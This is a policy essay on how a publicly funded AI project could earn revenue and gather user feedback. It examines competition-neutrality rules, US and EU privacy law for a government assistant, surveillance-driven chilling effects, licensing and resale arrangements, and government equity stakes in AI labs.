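One argument for neutrality rules is that they protect taxpayers as well as rivals. If a public project sells below its full cost, taxpayers cover the difference, perhaps without knowing how much they are paying. The low price could also drive out a small company with a better product, even if it did little harm to Anthropic or Google. Neutral prices may also make a project's sales more informative, because buying the model at full cost is stronger evidence that a customer values it than buying it at a subsidized price.

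Public-service unions reply that the rules focus on the state's advantages and neglect its disadvantages. EPSU, their European federation, lists greater accountability, duties to serve everyone and less freedom for managers as disadvantages. A government AI project might also pay less and buy more slowly than a private lab. Australia's complaints office found that government ownership gave Australia Post both advantages and disadvantages.

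Australian policy is based on the net advantage of state ownership, so a government business can subtract the disadvantages from the advantages. The Productivity Commission warns that this can weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose state ownership saves a project $500 million on borrowing but costs it $300 million through slow procedures. The project has to make a neutrality payment of $200 million. If its managers speed up the procedures and save $100 million, the payment rises to $300 million, and the project is no better off.

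The more serious objection is that the rules can block a service that private companies fail to supply, because the people who need it may not be able to afford a commercial price. The exceptions for public services are meant to prevent this, but a government has to show that there is a gap in the market. That would be fairly easy for a model like Spain's ALIA, which serves languages that commercial developers neglect, but much harder for a general assistant, since private labs already offer theirs free.

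The OECD accepts research as a good reason for public support, because other companies benefit from discoveries they did not pay for. It considers support for running costs more likely to distort competition than support for investment. A government could therefore justify paying for research and training more easily than covering the daily cost of a free public assistant. It could probably also give the model to its own staff and get their feedback without breaking neutrality rules, since it would not be offering anything on a market.

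## Privacy law and fear of surveillance as limits on a government assistant

Officials mostly ask a government assistant about their work. If a public project opened its assistant to everyone, people could also ask about illnesses, debts and arrests, and some would worry about who else in government might read the conversation. The project could lose feedback because privacy law stops it from using such conversations, or because people are too worried to start them.

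### One conversation, two assistants

Suppose an American on a disability benefit tells an assistant that he is depressed and has earned cash he didn't report, and asks whether he has to declare it. The table compares what could happen to that conversation at a private lab and at a federal agency that stores conversations under each user's account.

| | Private lab | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|
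| Who holds the conversation | The lab, often on a cloud company's machines | The agency or its contractor |
| Which staff may read it | Those the lab's own policies allow | Those who need it for their duties |
| What an outside investigator needs | Usually a warrant from a judge | A written request from the head of the investigator's agency |
| Who can refuse or narrow the request | The lab, by going to court | The agency, if it chooses to |
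| What governs training on it | The lab's terms and general privacy law | The purposes that Congress or the president has set |

Private labs sometimes read conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the messages of a user whom authorities later identified as the shooter in an attack in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the messages and banned the account but did not tell police because they saw no evidence of imminent planning, as The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports.

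The man with the unreported cash would be most at risk if the agency that pays his benefit also ran the assistant. Its fraud investigators could argue that they needed his conversation for their duties, and would then not need a warrant or an outside request. A government could reduce this risk by having the assistant run by an agency with no power over people's benefits, taxes or immigration status.

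### The Privacy Act of 1974

The *Privacy Act of 1974* governs how federal agencies handle records about citizens and permanent residents. According to the Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), the Act also covers government corporations, as well as contractors that manage such records for an agency. The government therefore couldn't avoid the Act by setting up the project as a government corporation.

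Four of the Act's rules would matter most to an assistant:

- The agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order.
- It must tell people what it will use their information for when it asks for it.
- It needs a person's written consent to pass on a record, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. One exception covers requests from law enforcement, and another covers a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose.
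- It must publish any new routine use at least 30 days in advance.

Most of these protections apply only if the agency actually looks records up by name or another personal identifier. Conversations stored under random numbers and searched only by topic would largely fall outside the Act. But an assistant has to find records by account to show people their old conversations or remember their circumstances, so these features, which make it more useful to each person, would probably bring it under the Act.

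The Act seems to let an agency's own engineers train on conversations without asking each user, provided Congress makes improving the assistant one of the agency's purposes. Training would be harder if one agency ran the assistant and another trained the model, because sharing the conversations would require users' consent, a routine use compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, or records that no longer identified anyone. APDU cites White House guidance that consent must not be open-ended, so a box marked "I agree to any use" would not be enough.

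An agency that deliberately breaks privacy rules owes at least $1,000 to each person entitled to damages, so 100,000 successful claims would cost it at least $100 million.

### Warrants for data that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court made an exception, known as the third-party doctrine, for information people voluntarily give to a business such as a bank. If the doctrine covered chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not protect anything users typed.

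The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in June 2026. In *Chatrie v. United States*, it ruled six to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained Google's location records for phones near the scene of a robbery. The majority compared the records to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when a company stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) argues that this reasoning could protect much of the other data people store with companies, though the ruling concerns only location.

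Conversations with a chatbot look more like private documents than cheques, but the courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published almost two months before the ruling, found no federal decision on the question. Pennsylvania's highest court had decided that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy.

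The Stored Communications Act may protect users in the meantime. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act requires a warrant for both a user's prompts and the model's replies. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant for them. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

Investigators can also use a warrant to identify a person from a conversation. In September 2025, investigators in a child exploitation case knew only a suspect's online name, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant to identify the user who had typed that question. New kinds of warrant can become common quickly. In 2016, Google received its first warrant for data on all the phones in an area. It received 982 such warrants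 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Companies can limit how much data the police get. In the robbery case, officers wanted more data on all 19 phones near the scene and settled for nine only because Google insisted. A user who types directly into an agency's assistant has no company to object on their behalf. Courts might eventually limit what one agency can pass to another, but the Supreme Court's ruling concerned data that the government had demanded from a business.

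### European rules on reuse

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal ground for it. Private labs often rely on "legitimate interests". *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), guidance from the French privacy regulator CNIL, sets three conditions for this ground: the interest, which can be commercial, must be lawful and specific, the data must be necessary, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate.

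A public authority can't use the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground for its official tasks, only for side activities such as managing its staff. It would normally process personal data on the ground that it needs the data for a task that EU or national law gives it. For a public assistant, parliament would probably have to pass a law making the service an official task and allowing training on conversations. Consent is a doubtful alternative because, according to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do.

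The GDPR also restricts reuse. An authority that collects a conversation to answer a question about benefits can use it for training only if training is compatible with the original purpose, or if the person consents or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the person. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if there are safeguards. A public laboratory could rely on this rule for experiments, but it would have more trouble describing routine product improvement as research.

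Privacy law also limits private labs. CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives the example of an online coaching service that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations. The clients expect confidentiality, so the service needs their consent.

The gap between private labs and public authorities may soon widen. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position that would add rules on AI to the GDPR, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Developers could use personal data to build and run AI on the ground of legitimate interests, though they would still have to weigh people's interests and let them object. This would do little for an authority that can't use that ground. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

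Another part of the proposal might help a public project. Data without names would not count as personal for a recipient who could not identify the people in it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data but added these standards alongside it. A ministry could then send conversations to a separate laboratory after removing the names. However, a message that mentions a rare illness, a village and a job may still identify its author.

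### A laboratory owned by several states

An international organisation would fall outside the Privacy Act, which covers only the US executive branch. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to such a body much as it restricts transfers to countries outside the EU. European authorities would therefore need suitable safeguards before sharing conversations with the organisation.

The treaty that sets up an international organisation usually gives it immunity from its members' courts and protects its files from their police. Users' conversations might therefore be safer with such an organisation than with a national agency. But a user whose conversation leaked might have no court to complain to, and users could reasonably fear that the largest member had informal access. The founders could write privacy rules into the treaty, appoint an independent supervisor and waive the organisation's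 immunity for privacy claims.

### What people did after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described how the agency collected data from internet companies. Researchers could then compare what people looked up before and after they learned of this data collection.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that other people had rated for sensitivity. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, users searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government, according to The Intercept (2016). Priceonomics reports that Americans cut back on terms such as "dirty bomb" but not on personal ones such as "escorts", while users abroad cut back on both.

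The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that sensitive searches fell 5%, and Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the drop lasted only a few months.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (Citizen Lab, 2016) found a larger effect on Wikipedia, where visits to articles about terrorist groups and their methods fell by nearly 30%, and by more for the topics that people rated most sensitive. Some of the fall may have happened because interest in terrorism was returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing, which took place two months before the disclosures.

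People's own accounts suggest that most did not change their behavior. Among Americans who knew about the surveillance, 17% told the Pew Research Center that they had changed how they used search engines. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% had not changed their own internet use. So a poll on whether people trust governments or AI companies more would be a weak predictor of which assistant they would use.

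Suppose a tenth of an assistant's conversations would be about sensitive subjects, and fear of surveillance prevents 30% of those. Total use falls by only 3%, so the project's staff might not notice. But they would need 43% more users to collect as many sensitive conversations as before, and the people who stayed away might have different problems from those who remained.

A government assistant could lose more than Wikipedia did, because nervous users can switch to a private lab's assistant, whereas Wikipedia's readers had no equally good encyclopedia to switch to. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over issues that included mass surveillance. Some users may therefore care how a developer deals with the government, though the dispute also gave Claude a lot of publicity.

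### Why a public assistant might still win trust

Governments already hold people's tax returns and, in many countries, their health records, so a state can keep sensitive records and still function. This is weaker evidence that people would volunteer their worries to a state assistant, because they have little choice about filing taxes. The special secrecy laws that legislatures have written for tax and census data are a more useful precedent. Legislatures could write a similar law for an assistant, requiring a warrant before any other agency read a conversation.

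Private assistants aren't confidential either. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The requirement to preserve new conversations lasted until September. According to Best Lawyers, another federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Someone who wants to hide unreported income therefore risks exposure by discussing it with either a government or a private assistant.

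Police who want to read a private lab's records usually have to persuade a judge first. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that without this protection people would be less willing to use AI to learn or seek help. A public project could offer the same protection only if the law required every agency to respect it, because a promise from the project's managers would not stop a later government from changing the policy.

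### What each protection costs in feedback

| Protection | Feedback the project would lose |
|---|---|
| Warrant before other agencies can read conversations | Almost none |
| Independent operator, outside ministers' control | Little, though ministries might share fewer of their own records |
| Deletion after 30 days | Problems that take months to appear |
| No accounts or names | How one person's needs change over time |
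| Training only with permission | Conversations of cautious users |
| Processing on the user's own device | Nearly everything, unless users choose to send it |

The first two protections are the cheapest. An independent operator, however, needs a law that guarantees its independence, because the Privacy Act allows a government corporation to give records to the police on written request, just as any other agency may.

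A project that deleted conversations after 30 days could still learn from them first, since Cursor's training cycle takes five hours. But a model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. CNIL warns that it may be technically impossible to apply people's privacy rights to a trained model, so the project would need to remove personal details before training.

The project would still have plenty of conversations to learn from if it asked users for permission. If the assistant had a million conversations a day and 5% of users agreed, the project would get about 50,000 a day. That is more than three times as many as Kleine Buening and colleagues used to improve a small model, although theirs were selected for being rich in feedback. But people who are willing to share their conversations may rarely ask about debt or depression.

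In July 2025, Google moved its location records from its own servers to people's phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for location data on all the phones in an area. But an assistant that ran entirely on a phone would have to use a much weaker model, because a frontier model is too large to fit.

A project could instead collect ratings that contain deliberate errors. Suppose each phone reports whether the assistant made a particular mistake, but sends the true answer only three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If a share y of phones report the mistake, the true share is about

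(y − 0.25) ÷ 0.5.

A single report reveals little. If the mistake affects 1% of users, only about 3% of those whose phones report it have experienced it. The project can still estimate the total, but to do so with the same precision, it needs four times as many users for a mistake that affects half of users and about 77 times as many for one that affects 1%. The method therefore works well for common complaints but badly for the rare faults that developers most need real users to find. It also shows only how common a mistake is, so the project would still need some complete conversations to learn how to correct it.

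### Steering political opinion

Some people would avoid a state assistant because they expected it to favour the government. The worry has some basis, since unwelcome search results about the war with Georgia prompted Russia's plan for Sputnik, a state search engine. A private lab can slant its answers too, but its users can compare them with a rival's. A pupil whose school allowed only the state's assistant would find that harder.

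If officials decided which complaints about the assistant counted as faults, they might correct answers that were unfair to the government faster than answers that were unfair to its opponents. After many rounds of training, the model could favour the government without anyone having ordered or planned it.

The Privacy Act generally forbids agencies to keep records of how identifiable people exercise their rights to free speech and religion, unless a statute or the person expressly allows it or the record belongs to an authorised police inquiry. This protects critics of the government but could force the project to discard complaints about bias or remove the names from them. An outside body could test for bias without reading anyone's conversations, by regularly asking the assistant matching questions about government and opposition policies and publishing the answers. The tests would cover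 only the questions the body thought to ask, so the project would still need some users willing to share their political conversations.

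## Ways to earn revenue and feedback without a government-run product

A public project could let someone else sell its model, which would avoid much of the trouble that Sputnik, Direct File and BBC Jam ran into. Its revenue would then depend on who receives customers' payments, and its feedback on who sees how they use the model.

| Arrangement | Who receives the money | Who sees how people use the model |
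|---|---|---|
| An existing lab builds the project's model under contract | The project, after paying the lab | Whoever runs the service, probably the lab |
| A public laboratory with shareholders | The laboratory, then its members as dividends | The laboratory, if it runs the service itself |
| Private firms resell access | The resellers and the project | The project sees requests, and the resellers see ratings and cancellations |
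| Private firms license the weights | The licensees, who pay the project a fee | The licensees |
| The project releases the weights free | Anyone who sells services built on them | Whoever runs the model |
| A private lab has shareholders in many countries | The lab and its shareholders | The lab |
| A government owns part of a private lab | The lab, and the government as a shareholder | The lab |

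### An existing lab as contractor

Under Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", the project could hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. These companies' staff would already know much about how people use AI models, which a new public laboratory would have to learn.

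The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the other founding members would hold a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% to companies and countries in stages, so that each sale could help pay for the next training run. It could raise money from investors as private labs do, although companies would get no votes.

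The project would own the models, but it wouldn't automatically get the records of their use. If the contractor sold a model through its own app, it would hold the conversations and could use them to improve its other products. The contract would have to give those records to the project and specify what the contractor could keep.

Voting could also slow learning from users. Under Forethought's proposal, deploying a model requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries it suggests. Members could manage that for a major new model, but for frequent small updates they would have to let the contractor act within limits approved in advance. Giving private companies the right to sell the models also counts as a major decision.

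Brundage's plan for a "CERN for AI" leaves commercialisation open but suggests some early commercial spin-offs, partly to keep political support. It also lists several ways to share the most capable models with the world, and the choice between them affects feedback as well as revenue. The project would see requests from people who used its models remotely, but not what people did with downloaded weights.

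### Dividends from a public laboratory

Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations propose in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European laboratory sell some of its work itself. A shareholder system would pay dividends from commercialised models and give participating countries and companies access to data and research. The laboratory could spend its revenue on more research or use it to reduce the cost to taxpayers.

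If private labs put everything they earn into the next training run, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect, a public laboratory that paid out half of its surplus would have to match them with the other half and whatever its members added.

Dividends might still be worth paying if they made members more willing to keep funding the project. But owners who expect a dividend may press the laboratory to build whatever sells best, and Reddel and Pataki want the laboratory to serve society rather than shareholders.

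### Resale and licensing

With wholesale access, private firms build products on a model that runs on the project's own computers. These firms usually have to send the earlier messages of a conversation with each new one, because the model doesn't retain them between requests. The project could therefore see many users' complaints and second attempts even without user ratings from the firms, but it wouldn't see cancelled subscriptions or which edits a programmer kept.

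A firm that licenses the weights runs the model on its own chips, so the project avoids the cost of serving users but no longer sees their requests. The project would also receive only a small part of what customers pay. At PitchBook's margin for Anthropic, a project would keep $4.4 billion from $10 billion of direct sales. If it instead charged licensees an assumed 15% of their sales, they would have to sell about $29 billion of services for the project to keep the same amount.

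Licensees might manage that if they already had many customers, as a large software company does. The project would then be in much the same position as Intelsat.

### Contract terms that return usage data

A project could make the return of usage data a condition of resale or licensing. The contract might require each firm to provide:

- a random sample of conversations, with names removed and users' reactions attached, from people who have agreed to this;
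- a small random group of users on whom the project can test a new version;
- reports of serious faults within a few days;
- standard counts of kept edits, repeated requests and abandoned tasks.

Firms would have good reasons to resist sharing their data with the project. Their records show what their customers want, and a model improved with those records would help their rivals too. If ten firms of equal size sold the same model, one that shared its data would bear the whole cost of collecting it and get about a tenth of the benefit. The project could solve this by requiring the same data from every firm and promising not to show one firm's records to another.

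The project could also offer resellers a discount in exchange for records of their customers' conversations. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens and a typical conversation uses 5,000, which costs the reseller five cents. A 20% discount would then cost the project one cent per record. Even if only one record in 100 were useful for training, each useful one would cost a dollar. The thousand specialists considered earlier would cost about $45 per judgment, though an expert's correction is usually worth more than a customer's complaint. Offering every reseller the same discount would also reduce the risk of complaints about unfair pricing.

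A licensee that runs the model itself could leave embarrassing conversations out of the sample, so the project would need the right to inspect the licensee's logs. Business customers' contracts would still prevent the project from seeing some data.

### Shares in private labs

Governments could also leave development and sales to private labs and own part of the companies. Under a model called open global investment, people, governments and funds from around the world would buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made part of this possible by letting far more investors own some of the company.

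A company owned this way would keep its customers, revenue and usage data, so the objection to a project without customers doesn't apply. But its public owners would have only the control that their votes and the host government's laws gave them. Most would be small shareholders in a company that still had to make a profit.

American officials have considered taking direct stakes in AI labs. Talks with OpenAI began in 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed the idea, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. By July 2026, Altman reportedly wanted every leading American developer to put 5% of its equity into a public fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's share at about $42.6 billion. The plan would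 probably need congressional approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger share of AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Congress on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies would pay the 50% tax in shares. A seven-member commission would use the votes attached to those shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

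Neither plan would give a lab money for training, because the lab would hand over shares without payment. The government might not receive much cash either, because a lab that reinvests its income has little left for dividends. If the government sold the OpenAI stake for $42.6 billion, it could fund a $30-billion-a-year public project for about 17 months. A 5% shareholder couldn't make a lab share its usage data with that project, though a commission with half the votes might be able to do so.

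Even a small stake could affect how the government regulates AI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that it would give officials a financial interest in whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. An alternative is a golden share. The White House received one in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto factory closures and some other decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it was unclear whether officials wanted something similar from AI labs. A government could use a golden share to protect a specific public interest without depending on the lab's profits.

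Little seems to have come of these plans so far. On 1 October, President Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By November, the administration had announced nearly 50 investment deals worth more than $30 billion. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) mentions deals in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, but none with an AI lab.

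Critics of such deals think politicians make poor investors. Tim Pawlenty, a former Republican governor who now leads a solar industry group, said that government is badly suited to picking winning companies and may favour those with good connections. Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman, doesn't see how a future president could sell the government's roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel without sinking the company's share price.

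Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, replies that government money can support long or risky projects that private investors would avoid. He says the deals have also attracted $28.5 billion of private capital. This argument is stronger for a mine than for a leading AI lab, because Anthropic raised about $79 billion by selling its own shares in a single offering.

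### What a ban on rivals would change

If member countries banned other frontier training, the project could sell even a clumsy product, because anyone there who wanted the most capable model would have to buy it from the project or its resellers.

A monopoly would also have less reason to improve its model. Suppose its current model earns $20 billion a year, and a better one would cost $6 billion to train and earn $24 billion in the year before it needed replacing. The monopoly would gain only $4 billion in income from the new model, which is less than the cost of training it. A private lab that would lose half its income to a rival if it kept its current model would gain $14 billion, so it would train the new one. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a monopoly's new product mostly replaces its own sales.

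A public owner might pay for the better model anyway, to help its hospitals or to stay ahead of countries outside the agreement, but progress would then depend on how much the owner's members want those benefits. As with Russia's Max, the number of users would be weak evidence of how good the product was.

Forethought's ban would leave some competition. It applies to training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and 15 times its estimate for GPT-5. Companies could sell models below that limit, and could train larger ones with the project's approval if they accepted checks on whether the models could automate AI research. As methods improved, the permitted models might become good enough for most customers. However, the project could change the limit, so it could shut out its competitors.

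The project could also create competition within the monopoly. It might hire two labs, let users compare their models without knowing which was which, and give more chips to the lab whose model they preferred. Two training runs would cost more than one, and the labs would duplicate some work, but the members would get a comparison that a single contractor couldn't provide.

### One or two steps behind the frontier

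Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest a less ambitious goal. They want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared open model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier, mainly to keep the market competitive. They think a public frontier model is probably out of reach, given the trouble Meta and xAI have had.

Following the leading AI developers would cost a project much less than trying to match them. According to projections by Abecassis and colleagues, a project that trained at the previous year's scale in 2028 would spend about 42% as much as the leaders, before any savings from cheaper chips or published methods. It would also need less feedback of its own, because the leaders' products would already show which features people wanted. But it would still have to find out for itself how well its model handled its members' languages, laws and public services.

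Whether an older model is good enough depends on what limits its usefulness. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a newer model wouldn't remove that work. They also cite the $27 billion American programme to digitise hospital records. More than a decade after it began, doctors spend about half their day on those records. These examples are convincing for large organisations that change slowly, but less so for cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newest model.

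The shared model would also be a form of insurance. Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry that the leading labs or their governments might restrict access, or that one company might come to control the market. If the model cost €5 billion a year and would save its members €100 billion in a year when they lost access, it would be worth paying for as long as the yearly chance of that was above 5%. (Both sums are only illustrative.)

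This insurance would depend on public money indefinitely. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the weights to stay open by default, so anyone could run the model without paying the project or reporting problems to it. The project could earn some money and collect some feedback by hosting a version itself, but companies could offer the same model for less.

One commenter on the essay, who co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, no longer favours a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier, but is also sceptical of relying on open models. Another reader argues that if competition makes AI models unprofitable, Europe should support companies that use them instead of paying to compete. That would be cheaper, but it would leave Europe without a model of its own if access were cut off.

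A project that follows the leaders also depends on them. If the leaders kept their methods secret and restricted access to their models at the same time, the project would have less to learn from just when its members needed the project most.
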